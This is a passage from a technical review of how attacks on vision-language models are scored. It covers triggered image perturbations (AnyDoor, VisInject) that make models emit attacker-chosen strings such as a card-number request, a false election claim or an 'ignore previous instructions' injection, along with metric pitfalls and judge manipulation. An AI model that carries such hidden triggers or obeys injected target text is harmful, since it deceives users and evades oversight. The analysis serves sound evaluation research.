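| Length of answer | BLEU@4 (no smoothing) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 0 | 80 |
| 10 words | 66 | 90 |
| 50 words | 95 | 98 |

In each row the model may have got one fact wrong, so scores from datasets with different typical answer lengths are hard to compare. Lu and colleagues report BLEU@4 scores of 45.1 for VQAv2 and 41.4 for SVIT with a six-pixel border. SVIT's questions call for complex reasoning and probably draw longer answers. We can't tell from these two scores which dataset had more answers that kept their meaning.

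### What a BLEU@4 of 45 means

AnyDoor's 45.1 on VQAv2 measures only how closely the wording of the model's answers under attack matches that of its own clean answers, which serve as the reference. It is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. If the perturbation happened to correct a mistake in a clean answer, the score would fall.

*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* gives a worked example in which the fractions of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is about 0.42 (our arithmetic), so a text in which five out of six words match the references gets a BLEU score in the low forties. A score of 45 therefore does not mean that 45% of the words matched.

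In the bicycle example, "the man is riding a blue bicycle along the road" contains one error and two harmless changes of wording. It scores 43 on BLEU@4 and 70 on ROUGE-L, close to AnyDoor's averages of 45.1 and 73.1. "The man is riding his red bicycle along the road" has no error that matters, but it scores 32 and 70.

The averages also fit a different set of answers. If 90 of the 200 answers had stayed the same and the other 110 had scored zero, the average BLEU@4 would again be 45. To match the ROUGE-L average, the 110 changed answers would need to average about 51, which is plausible, since a correct paraphrase and an irrelevant sentence can both reach 42. So an average BLEU@4 of 45 could come from an attack that slightly rewords every answer, or from one that leaves nearly half unchanged and ruins the rest, which a user would notice sooner.

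If Lu and colleagues averaged the scores of individual answers, at most 90 of the 200 can have been four or more words long and unchanged, because any such answer scores 100. Their ideal condition, that the perturbed image gives the same answer as the clean one whenever the trigger is absent, therefore failed for most answers of that length. Reporting exact match against the clean answer for LLaVA-1.5, as they did for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, would have shown how many answers changed.

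Large drops are easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues placed the trigger at a random position in the question instead of at the start, and concluded that this does not reduce the attack's effectiveness. On SVIT, the exact target string still appeared in 73.5% of triggered answers. But the scores for untriggered questions fell from 41.4 to 7.8 on BLEU@4 and from 61.3 to 28.4 on ROUGE-L. On the DALL-E dataset, they fell from 46.6 to 16.8 on BLEU@4 and from 76.0 to 49.1 on ROUGE-L. Harmless rewording or differences in settings within one paper could not plausibly explain a ROUGE-L of 28, which is lower than the irrelevant banana sentence scores against the bicycle one. On these two datasets, the attack with a movable trigger had lost most of its stealth, which the success rate does not measure.

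### When the two scores disagree

BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L can rank the same attacks in different orders. Lu and colleagues tested corner patches of five widths on VQAv2. The narrowest rarely produced the target string, and these are the results for the other four on questions without the trigger:

| Patch width | BLEU@4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 44.0 | 72.3 |
| 48 pixels | 44.9 | 68.8 |
| 56 pixels | 36.0 | 70.2 |
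| 64 pixels | 39.3 | 68.0 |

Patches of 64 pixels preserved the answers better than patches of 56 pixels by BLEU@4, but worse by ROUGE-L. The conflict is sharper between 48 and 56 pixels, where the 48-pixel patches scored almost nine points higher on BLEU@4 but 1.4 points lower on ROUGE-L.

How much a changed word lowers BLEU@4 depends on its position, whereas ROUGE-L depends only on how many words remain in order. Suppose the reference is "The man is riding a red bicycle down the street." The answer "The man is pushing a red scooter down the street" changes the fourth and seventh words, which breaks every run of four words, so it scores 0 on BLEU@4 and 80 on ROUGE-L. "The man is riding a red bicycle past some shops" changes the last three words but keeps the first seven intact, so it scores 64 on BLEU@4 and 70 on ROUGE-L. Of these two kinds of attack, one that scatters small changes through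 an answer will look more damaging on BLEU@4, and one that changes only the ending will look more damaging on ROUGE-L. The average scores do not show which of these the patches did.

Lin noticed the same property. ROUGE-L gives the same score to a candidate that shares four consecutive letters with a seven-letter reference and one that shares the same four letters spread out. He proposed a variant, ROUGE-W, that gives more credit to consecutive matches and scores the two candidates 0.571 and 0.286. Attack papers rarely seem to use it.

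BLEU and ROUGE-L usually put settings in the same order. Lu and colleagues tested fifteen settings on VQAv2 with perturbations made from 40 samples. By our count, the two scores disagree on the order of ten of the 105 possible pairs, and most of those pairs score within a few points of each other. With 200 questions, gaps that small may be due to chance. If the ROUGE-L scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the standard error of an average is about 2 points, and the 2.2-point gap between the 56-pixel and 64-pixel patches is well within chance. When the two scores conflict, I would read a sample of the answers before ranking two attacks on preservation.

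### Overlap scores in other studies

The same difficulties appear in other free-text tasks, such as image captioning. *CaptionSmiths* (Saito, 2025) compares captioning models using human captions as references. On images from the NoCaps benchmark, the VLM BLIP-3 beat Qwen-2-VL on BLEU@4 by 7.3 to 2.7 and on ROUGE by 33.5 to 25.0. On METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts word stems and synonyms, Qwen-2-VL won by 30.7 to 26.4. The order was the same on the other three sets of images in that comparison. Qwen-2-VL's BLEU@4 is probably low because its captions are longer than the human ones or worded differently. Its score of 2.7 does not mean that it describes 2.7% of pictures correctly. Scores also depend heavily on the reference, since answers under attack score around 45 when the reference is the model's own text.

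Some evaluators choose the score according to the kind of answer. *Echoes of Ownership* (Xia, 2026), a paper on tracing the origin of fine-tuned models, reports accuracy on four question sets, including TextVQA, and BLEU and ROUGE on a fifth, PaintingForm. That division makes sense if PaintingForm needs answers in sentences.

Overlap scores suit attacks on explanations, because an explanation is always a sentence or more. In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer a question about a picture and then justify the answer. Their attacks reword the question or remove an object from the picture that the question doesn't concern, and they are not universal. They scored the models' explanations against human-written ones using BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning. On the VQA-X dataset,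 ROUGE-L was 47.0 and 47.1 under two older image attacks and 43.0 under the new one.

A gap of four points is modest, and a reader can't tell from it whether the explanations became wrong or only different. The four BLEU scores for the same answers can also differ widely, so quoting one without saying which it is can mislead. For one of the image attacks on VQA-X, they are 65.3, 48.2, 35.4 and 25.7. Yeh and colleagues also report each score twice, once for all explanations and once for those that accompany a correct answer. This is useful because an explanation of a wrong answer will usually differ from the human one simply because the answer is wrong.

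Researchers disagreed from the start about how well these scores match human judgement. Contrary to what Papineni and colleagues had reported, Turian (2003) found low correlations between automatic scores and human judgements of machine translation. The human judges also agreed surprisingly little with one another, and a simpler score based on single words was more reliable than BLEU on the systems compared. Lin checked ROUGE by correlating each system's average score with its average score from human judges, for example over 149 summaries by each of 12 systems. This kind of check supports comparisons between systems' averages. It gives much less support for judging a single answer, which an evaluator must do to count how many answers an attack has spoiled.

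## Scoring by meaning: human judgement and language-model judges

Given the reference "yellow", a person would accept the answer "The banana is yellow.", although exact match gives it zero. But human judgement takes a lot of time. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) needed 106 hours of annotators' time to rate the answers of five models. Many evaluators now use a language model, called a judge, to rate answers instead.

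### How a judge reaches a verdict

Native speakers wrote the questions in CUS-QA from Wikipedia pages about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and some of the questions are about a picture. Most of the reference answers are short noun phrases. The main judge was LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open, text-only model. The prompt for each answer followed a fixed template, which described the task as judging a trivia game, gave the question, the contestant's answer and the correct answer, and ended with "Answer 'Yes' or 'No' and nothing else." The score is the share of answers that got a "Yes".

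For the banana question, such a judge would receive the question, "The banana is yellow." and "yellow", but not the photograph, so its only information about the picture would come from the reference. If the reference is the model's own clean answer, a "Yes" means only that the attack left the answer's meaning unchanged.

The instructions must also settle what counts as a good answer. Libovický and colleagues gave their human annotators four yes/no criteria:

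| Criterion | What the annotator checks |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer agrees with the reference in substance; minor errors are allowed |
| Truthfulness | Everything in the answer is true; a refusal fails |
| Relevance | The answer gives what the question asks for, suitably specific, and nothing else |
| Coherence | The answer is grammatical and in the right language |

When an attack inserts text, an answer can meet one of these criteria and fail another. "The banana is yellow. Visit our shop today." is correct under the first definition, because the annotators could accept an answer that also contained irrelevant statements, but it fails on relevance. The CUS-QA judge rated only correctness, so an evaluator who reused its prompt to check whether a triggered attack stays hidden might well give full marks to an answer that exposes the attack. The evaluator could add a question about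 relevance, or search the answer for the target string with an ordinary program. VisInject avoids part of the problem by rating disruption and injection separately.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of a judge is how often its verdict matches a person's. But two raters who guess will also match some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "correct". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In this invented example, a person and a judge rate the same 100 answers:

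| | Person: correct | Person: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge: wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so pₒ is 0.80. One marks 50% of the answers correct and the other marks 60%. By chance, both would mark an answer "correct" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and "wrong" 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, so pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

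Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers are wrong, which is the aim of an untargeted attack. Suppose a person accepts only 10 of 100 answers under attack, and a language-model judge outputs "No" for all of them. The two agree on 90% of the answers, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

### Agreement with people on ordinary answers

*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings et al., 2023) compared automatic scoring with human judgement on questions about plants, animals and landmarks, each with a single reference answer. Experts answered 100 of the questions using the relevant Wikipedia page, with three people answering each question, and another expert judged whether each answer matched the reference. Exact match agreed with this judge in 68% of cases. In every disagreement, exact match rejected an answer the judge had accepted, even though Mensink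 and colleagues had relaxed its rules for years and number ranges. BERT Matching, a small language model trained to decide whether two answers to a question are equivalent, agreed with the expert judge in 96% of cases.

Most of these answers were right, which raises any lenient scorer's agreement with the human judge. For 86% of the questions, the majority of the three experts matched the reference. If about 86% of the individual answers were also right, a program that accepted every answer would have agreed with the judge about 86% of the time. Under that assumption, we calculate a kappa of about 0.84 for BERT Matching and 0.32 for exact match, so BERT Matching is still far ahead.

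Libovický and colleagues worked with answers from language models. Two native speakers rated each answer, and it counted as correct only if both accepted it. They then compared several automatic scores with these ratings in two ways. One comparison asks whether a score ranks whole models in the same order as people do, and the other whether it separates right from wrong on single answers. The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

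| Score | Ranking models, text questions | Ranking models, picture questions | Single answers, text questions | Single answers, picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.733 | 0.667 | not reported | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.477 | 0.370 |
| chrF (overlap of short runs of characters) | 0.867 | 0.550 | 0.594 | 0.409 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B as judge | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.807 |

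The overlap scores ranked models fairly well on text questions. Libovický and colleagues attribute this to the many names among the answers, which are either present or absent in a model's output. On picture questions, BLEU and ROUGE-L did moderately worse and chrF did much worse. The rankings are coarse because people rated only five models. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9 (our arithmetic).

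The single-answer columns matter more for counting successful attacks. ROUGE-L's score of 0.37 on picture questions is weak. The judge did about as well on picture questions as on text questions, even though its prompt did not include the picture.

The judge looks slightly worse by kappa than by raw agreement. Out of every 100 answers to the text questions, the judge and the annotators both accepted 29 and both rejected 61, while the judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 4 (rounding loses one). Agreement was 91% and kappa about 0.80, while the two annotators' own kappa on text questions averaged 0.87 (our arithmetic). On pictures from Slovakia, with questions in Slovak, agreement rose to 95% but kappa fell to about 0.75, because most answers were wrong and easy to reject. People accepted 13 of every 100 answers to these questions, and the judge rejected 4 of those 13. The annotators'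 kappa with each other was 0.90.

The judge also made mistakes on the same questions from one model to the next. It repeatedly misjudged answers to questions about the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava, and Libovický and colleagues could not find out why. Testing more models will not average out errors of this kind.

*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with stronger judges, tested how well VLMs remember long conversations that contain pictures. Ren and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, against the consensus of three human annotators and against a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The two judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93, but two language models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between judges can't replace agreement with people. Qwen3-VL-235B was also one of the models under test and graded its own answers, which makes a check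 by a judge from another developer more valuable.

### What these studies leave unknown about attacks

All three studies used answers from people or models that nobody had attacked. Their wrong answers were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong town or the wrong year. An attack can produce the same word forty times, a fluent sentence about something else, or a correct answer with an advertisement at the end. How often a judge accepts such replies is an open question, and it affects the size of the measured effect. A judge's score depends on its two error rates:

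measured score = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that are really correct, s is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The CUS-QA counts for text questions give s = 29/33, or 88%, and f = 5/66, or 8%. Suppose an attack really lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%, a drop of 60 points. The table shows what this judge would report if its f stayed the same on attacked answers, and if it changed (our arithmetic):

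| Wrong answers accepted under attack | Clean score | Score under attack | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, as on ordinary answers | 72 | 24 | 48 |
| 0%, because gibberish is easy to reject | 72 | 18 | 54 |
| 20%, because off-topic replies confuse the judge | 72 | 34 | 38 |

If a judge accepts the same share s of correct answers and the same share f of wrong answers on clean and attacked inputs, the measured drop in accuracy is the real drop multiplied by s − f, and an evaluator who knows s and f can correct for it. If f changes with the kind of answer, using the same judge and prompt for clean and attacked inputs does not remove the error. The measured drops for two equally damaging attacks could then differ by 16 points only because one attack produces gibberish and the other produces plausible wrong answers.

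Ren and colleagues provide limited, indirect evidence of how often a judge accepts wrong answers. When they removed the pictures from 634 questions that depended on them, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.13% to 1.74%. If the judge used for their main results also scored this test, it accepted at most about 2% of the wrong answers given without the pictures. The test resembles an attack that keeps the model from seeing the picture, but in many of its replies the model may have said that the picture was missing, and any judge would reject those.

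The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of attacked answers. Even a small sample is useful, though the estimate will be imprecise. For example, if people reject 100 of the sampled answers and the judge accepts 8 of those, the 95% Wilson interval for f runs from about 4% to 15% (our arithmetic).

### An infrared patch scored by a judge

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, used language-model judges to evaluate a universal patch against VLMs. The patch is a black pattern of curved lines on a square whose side is a quarter of the height of the person it sits on. They applied the same pattern to 300 infrared images of people and tested it on classification, captioning and VQA. Five VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, wrote the captions and answers after further training on infrared data.

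In classification, the attack succeeds if the model's top label is anything other than "person", so no judge is needed. For VQA, a language-model judge marks each answer right or wrong, and the average gives a score from 0 to 100. For captions, the judge awards up to 30 points for consistency of meaning, which Hu and colleagues rescale to 100. On both language tasks, the attack's effect is the drop in score from the clean output to the attacked one. A model that scores 40 on clean images can't lose more than 40 points, so drops are hard to compare between models without their clean scores.

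Hu and colleagues report that the shared patch lowered performance on all three tasks. The classification results show how much the effect depends on the image encoder:

| Image encoder | ASR of the new patch | Best ASR among three older patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.33% | 22.67% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.67% | 34.00% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 48.00% | 27.67% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.33% | 20.67% |

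The older patches, which Hu and colleagues adapted to the same regions of the image, changed the label on 18% to 34% of the pictures. Some of these changes may come from covering part of the person. The remaining gap is very wide for OpenAI CLIP and much narrower for Meta-CLIP.

A judge based on GPT-5 also rated how natural the images looked, on a five-point scale. Clean infrared images averaged 3.26, images with the new patch averaged 2.25 to 2.37 depending on the encoder, and images with the older patches averaged 2.04 to 2.26. The differences between patches are mostly a tenth or two of a point, and without repeated ratings it is hard to tell whether they exceed the noise in the judge's scores. The drop of about one point from the clean images is more likely to be real, and it is unsurprising because a black grid on a person's chest is plainly visible.

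Hu and colleagues used the same judge prompt for clean and attacked outputs, which is good practice, but left larger human validation and tests of the judge's sensitivity to future work. Until someone does that work, the classification results are more reliable than the drops in VQA and captioning scores, which depend on how the judge scores disrupted text.

### Short answers and new versions of the judge

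A judge can accept a very short answer because it contains too little to be wrong. If the reference is "golden retriever" and the attacked model says "dog" or "animal", a lenient judge may accept the answer even though the perturbation has removed the detail the question asked for. People find these cases difficult too. Libovický and colleagues found that annotators agreed least on relevance, the criterion that covers whether an answer is specific enough (average kappa 0.70, against 0.84 for correctness).

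Their judge was not lenient overall, as it rejected 12% of the right answers to text questions and accepted 8% of the wrong ones. But many of their questions ask for a name, and a vague answer to "Which Slovak cave is in the picture?" is obviously insufficient. It is less obvious whether a vague answer to an everyday VQA question is enough. The evaluator can reduce this doubt by telling the judge that an answer must be at least as specific as the reference. Yes/no questions don't need a judge, since a program can compare the words.

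The judge can also change, because companies update the models they offer online and eventually withdraw them. If an evaluator scores the clean answers in March and the attacked answers in September, part of the measured drop may come from a new version of the judge. Even judges that agree closely can differ enough to reverse a close comparison. If two judges have a kappa of 0.93 and each accepts half of the answers, they disagree on 3.5% of them, or 7 answers in a test of 200 questions like AnyDoor's (our arithmetic). Evaluators can avoid the problem by saving every answer and scoring all of them again with one version. This is easier with an open model such as LLaMA 3.3, because anyone can keep a copy of the exact version.

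### Judges that see the image

Some judges receive the image as well as the text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that small changes to the image can raise the scores such judges give. They studied judges that rate generated images for quality or safety, not judges of VQA answers. They tested three common designs: taking the model's probability of answering "Yes" to a single question as the score, splitting the criterion into many small questions, and asking for a numerical rating. The attacker could alter the image but not the judge's instructions. All three designs were vulnerable, even to simple adaptations of existing attacks. An attack that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to simple questions about the image transferred between designs.

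The perturbations in an attack on a VQA model have a different purpose, so they wouldn't necessarily also inflate a judge's scores, but they could still mislead it. Many VLMs use some version of CLIP to read images, and Kim and colleagues aimed their universal pattern at the vision encoder. A judge with the same or a similar encoder may misread the perturbed banana as blue, just as the target model did, and mark "The banana is blue." as correct. The attack would then look weaker than it was, especially where it worked best.

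A text-only judge is therefore safer whenever the reference contains the information needed for scoring. This is true of most VQA tests with human answers and of comparisons with the clean answer. In CUS-QA, a judge without the pictures agreed with people about as well on picture questions as on text questions, which suggests that leaving out the pictures makes scoring little worse.

A text-only judge can't check details that are missing from the reference. If the reference is "yellow" and the model answers "It is yellow and lies on a green plate", the judge can't check whether the plate is green. For captions and long explanations, the judge therefore needs an image, and it should be the clean one. The clean image is always available for a digital perturbation. When a physical patch is filmed on somebody's clothing, there is no clean copy of the same frame, so human raters seem the better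 option.

A judge can still be manipulated when it doesn't see the image. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers manipulated text judges with carefully worded text. In a targeted attack, the judge reads words that the attacker chose, and a target string that claims the answer is correct might sway the verdict. A program should therefore search for the target string before the judge reads anything, because a string search isn't affected by what the text claims.

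## Disrupted answers, delivered answers and preserved answers

"Attack success rate" can refer to disruption, when the perturbation changes the model's answer, or delivery, when the answer contains what the attacker chose. Triggered attacks also aim for preservation, meaning that answers to questions without the trigger stay the same.

If none of the clean answers contain the target string, every attacked answer that contains it has changed. The delivery rate therefore can't exceed the disruption rate on the same set of answers, but it can be far lower.

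### Two rates for one attack

Pang Liu and Yingjie Lao measured both events in *VisInject*. They made 21 patterns for seven target strings, including a web address, a request for the user's card number and a false claim about an election. They added each pattern to the same seven pictures (three photographs and four screenshots or scanned documents), with a limit of ε = 16/255. Four small open VLMs then answered 15 everyday questions, such as "Describe this image", about the clean and perturbed pictures, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

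Their first measure of disruption is a program that compares the two answers letter by letter:

similarity = 2M / T

T is the number of characters in both answers together. M is the number of characters that match, which the program finds by taking the longest stretch the two answers share and then repeating the search on either side of it. Liu and Lao count an answer as changed if the similarity is below 0.85. For the clean answer "The banana is yellow.", the rule works out as follows (our arithmetic):

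| Answer under attack | Similarity | Counted as changed |
|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | 0.90 | no |
| "The banana is blue." | 0.80 | yes |
| "It is yellow." | 0.65 | yes |

The last answer is correct and still scores lower than the wrong one. The program measures changes of wording, as BLEU and ROUGE-L do.

The second measure is a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It read the question, the target string and both answers, and graded disruption as none, slight, substantial or complete. It also graded delivery. "Confirmed" means that the target string appears word for word or nearly so. "Partial" means something of the same kind, such as "account number" where the target asks for a card number, and "weak" means only a fragment of the theme. The table counts substantial and complete disruption as a change, and any grade of delivery above "none" as target-related content:

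| Model | Answer pairs | Changed, by string similarity | Changed, by the judge | Any target-related content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000% |
| All four | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.756% |

The attack looks very strong on three of these models if only the first rate is reported, and barely effective if only the last is. Liu and Lao put the gap at roughly 90 to 1, which is close to the 88 obtained by dividing 66.4 by 0.756. In one passage they derive the same ratio from the judge's 46.6%, but dividing 46.6 by 0.756 gives only 62.

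The choice between fixed checks and a language-model judge matters less in some other settings. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the same six attacks on tool-using agents succeeded 76.7% of the time under fixed checks and 83.3% under a language-model judge.

### The fifty deliveries

The 0.756% represents 50 answers, of which the judge graded 31 as weak, 17 as partial and 2 as confirmed. Some of the weak ones are hard to accept as deliveries. For the false claim about an election, Liu and Lao's examples include answers with the words "PRESIDENT" or "CINEMA". For a target that urges the user to buy something, one example describes a photograph of a dog as containing "advertisements and posters". A model that can no longer identify what is in the image might mention posters whatever the attacker's target was.

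The partial cases have a similar weakness. Nine of the 17 belong to the card-number target. In the example Liu and Lao describe, the clean picture is a scanned shipping bill, and the model reported a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. Any model that misreads a bill could invent such details.

Both confirmed cases use the same screenshot of program code, the same question (a request to extract all the text) and the same model, Qwen2.5-VL, and differ only in the pattern. The answer that Liu and Lao print contains the web address but not the verb that precedes it in the target string, so the Contain score would count it as a failure. The address, www.example.com, is a common placeholder in documentation, and a model that mistakes a blurred screenshot for a web browser could produce it without help from the attacker. The 0.030% figure (2 of 6,615) therefore overstates how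 often the attack delivered the exact phrase.

Liu and Lao also conclude that the deliveries cluster on screenshots and documents, but this is true only of the two confirmed ones. Across all 50, the delivery rate was 0.77% for the four screenshots and documents (29 of 3,780 answers) and 0.74% for the three photographs (21 of 2,835), by our arithmetic. The target made a much larger difference. The web address was delivered in 15 of 945 answers, and an instruction to ignore previous instructions was never delivered. Disruption by string similarity was between 66.2% and 66.5% for all seven targets.

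The judge may have missed some deliveries or reported some that did not occur. Liu and Lao calibrated it against labels from Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, although they say that they used "a human labeller". Claude graded 100 pairs drawn at random within categories and ten more that the researchers had picked because they showed a delivery. Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.77 for delivery and 0.50 for disruption, or 0.64 for disruption when near misses on the four-step scale received partial credit. A human reviewer checked the ten picked cases, but the agreement figures include no human labels.

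According to Claude, the judge missed two of three partial deliveries and two of six weak ones, which is why Liu and Lao call their delivery rates an under-count. If the judge missed the same shares everywhere, there would be about 100 real deliveries, and the ratio of 88 would fall to about 44 (our arithmetic), but nine cases are too few to support that correction. The comparison with Claude also can't rule out an over-count. The judge reported no delivery where Claude found none, but with about 100 such pairs, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate extends to nearly 4%, and a rate below 1% would be enough to produce all 50 reported deliveries. People could check for an over-count by reading those 50 answers.

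The gap between disruption and delivery remains large under any reading of the 50 cases. But the ratio between them is unstable because its denominator depends on a handful of borderline verdicts.

### BLIP-2's exact zero

BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and none of its answers changed. Liu and Lao suggest that the model's design filters out the perturbation. BLIP-2 shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and compresses it into 32 tokens before the language model receives it. They propose that this bottleneck might be a lightweight defence for other models.

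An appendix to the same paper points to a simpler explanation. BLIP-2 repeated the question for both clean and perturbed pictures, so the perturbation had nothing to change. The stored verdicts fit this account. Liu and Lao saved one verdict for each distinct combination of target, question and answers. The 4,475 verdicts cover 6,615 pairs, so 2,140 pairs are repeats. If BLIP-2's answers depended only on the question, its 2,205 pairs would contain only 105 distinct combinations (seven targets times 15 questions) and would account for 2,100 of the repeats, by our arithmetic. The model may have received its questions in a format it was not trained on, though this is a guess.

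InstructBLIP has the same kind of bottleneck, and its VQAv2 score fell sharply under Kim and colleagues' pattern, which had the same limit of ε = 16/255. BLIP-2 itself often produced the target string in the AnyDoor study, although that attack used a visible border.

Without BLIP-2, the figures for the other three models are (our arithmetic):

| | All four models | Without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, by string similarity | 66.4% | 99.5% |
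| Changed, by the judge | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Any target-related content | 0.756% | 1.13% |
| Ratio of the first row to the third | 88 | 88 |

The ratio stays the same because BLIP-2 adds the same number of pairs to both denominators and no successes to either numerator. However, the pooled rates do not describe any of the four models.

BLIP-2's disruption rate of zero also explains a trend that Liu and Lao interpret as a property of the attack. They made patterns using two, three or four models and tested each pattern on the models used to make it. Disruption rose from 50.0% to 66.2% to 74.7%, and they conclude that using more models broadens the attack. But BLIP-2 was always one of the models, so the highest possible rate was 50% with two models, 66.7% with three and 75% with four. The measured rates are almost exactly what would result if every model except BLIP-2 were fully disrupted.

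### What random noise would show

Liu and Lao report no control with random noise, in which each pixel of a picture shifts randomly by up to 16 steps. Such a control matters most for the string-similarity rate. The models wrote up to about 150 tokens per answer. Even with greedy decoding, a slight change in the pixels can change one close choice between two words, and every word after it may then differ. Harmless noise could therefore push many long answers below a similarity of 0.85.

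If random noise changed 90% of the answers by string similarity, the 99.5% would be weak evidence that the pattern did anything special, whereas if noise changed 5%, nearly all of the effect would come from the pattern. The judge's rate would probably be less sensitive to noise, because the judge ignores minor rewording, but it needs the same check because the prompt told the judge that it was evaluating attacks and labelled which answer came from the attacked picture. Liu and Lao varied the order of the two answers to prevent the judge from favouring a position, but the labels remained. This information could bias the judge towards finding damage, and testing it on answers to randomly noisy pictures, with the same label, would show how often that happens.

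For delivery, the better control is a pattern made for a different target. If the web address also appears when the attacker's target was the card number, the model is producing it by itself. Liu and Lao already have the data for this control, since they used all seven targets on every picture and released the answers. The check would only require searching the answers from the other six targets for the address and words such as "account number".

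These results also come from models with fewer than four billion parameters. The only test on a larger model was a single upload of the successful screenshot to GPT-4o, which transcribed the code correctly, mentioned distortion in the picture and left out the address. Liu and Lao did not keep the transcript.

### Failed attacks preserve answers best

A triggered attack that has no effect preserves every answer. An unperturbed image would score 100 on BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L against the clean answers, but 0 on exact match with the target string. A high preservation score therefore counts in an attack's favor only if the attack also produces the target string.

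On VQAv2, the narrowest corner patches in the AnyDoor study, 32 pixels wide and made from 40 samples, produced the fixed hostile sentence in only 3.0% of triggered answers (6 of 200). They also had the best preservation scores that Lu and colleagues report for that dataset, with a BLEU@4 of 60.1 and a ROUGE-L of 80.2. According to the table's caption, higher values mean greater effectiveness, which is misleading for this row because the attack rarely delivered its sentence.

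Failures of this kind also appear when the attacker asks for something difficult. Lu and colleagues tried several kinds of target string with a six-pixel border. Each cell gives exact match with the trigger, then BLEU@4 without it:

| Target | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile sentence (default) | 89.5 / 45.1 | 95.0 / 41.4 | 95.5 / 46.6 |
| Short insult | 90.0 / 43.0 | 93.5 / 43.6 | 97.0 / 49.9 |
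| Function call | 46.5 / 53.9 | 0.0 / 52.2 | 0.0 / 57.9 |
| Ten random pairs of trigger and target (average) | 65.1 / 48.4 | 89.3 / 38.1 | 90.6 / 45.1 |

On each dataset, BLEU@4 was higher for the function call than for any other target. Across all the paper's results, the highest BLEU@4 and the highest ROUGE-L on each of the three datasets came from an attack that delivered its target in at most 3% of cases (our count). Ranking the settings by preservation alone would therefore put failed attacks first.

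The shorter insult did about as well as the default sentence, so length alone does not explain why the function call failed. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to too little computation in making the pattern. The averages over ten random pairs include both hostile sentences and code-like targets, and the paper gives no separate results for each pair, so the 65.1 on VQAv2 may combine targets that nearly always worked with others that nearly always failed.

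Patches that almost never delivered the target still changed much of the wording, lowering the preservation score from 100 to 60.1. This may be because they cover the corners of the picture or because the pattern disturbs the model in other ways. The successful 48-pixel patches lowered the score to 44.9. Some of that drop may therefore come from putting any patches on the image, and testing patches of random pixels would show how much.

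A joint score would count a test question as a success only if the model gives the target string when the trigger is present and its clean answer when the trigger is absent. An attack that does nothing would score zero, as would one that produces the target string every time. Computing the score requires the individual answers, but the published totals limit its range. If a share d of the questions passes the first test and a share s passes the second, the joint score is at least d + s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of d and s.

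InstructBLIP had exact-match scores of 70.5 with the trigger and 73.0 without it, so its joint score, the share of questions on which the attack met both of its aims, is between 43.5% and 70.5%. BLIP-2's scores were 42.5 and 60.5, so its joint score is between 3% and 42.5%, or 6 to 85 questions. We calculated these ranges assuming that both conditions used the same 200 questions.

### Cropping and noise on attacked images

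Preservation also rises when something weakens an attack that used to work. Lu and colleagues altered the attacked images in two ways, by cropping, resizing and rescaling them and by adding Gaussian noise (random changes to the pixels, most of them small). They used the six-pixel border and the default target:

| Dataset | Alteration | Exact match with trigger | BLEU@4 without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
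| VQAv2 | None | 89.5 | 45.1 |
| VQAv2 | Crop, resize, rescale | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| VQAv2 | Gaussian noise | 74.0 | 43.2 |
| SVIT | None | 95.0 | 41.4 |
| SVIT | Crop, resize, rescale | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| SVIT | Gaussian noise | 85.5 | 38.6 |
| DALL-E | None | 95.5 | 46.6 |
| DALL-E | Crop, resize, rescale | 95.5 | 46.4 |
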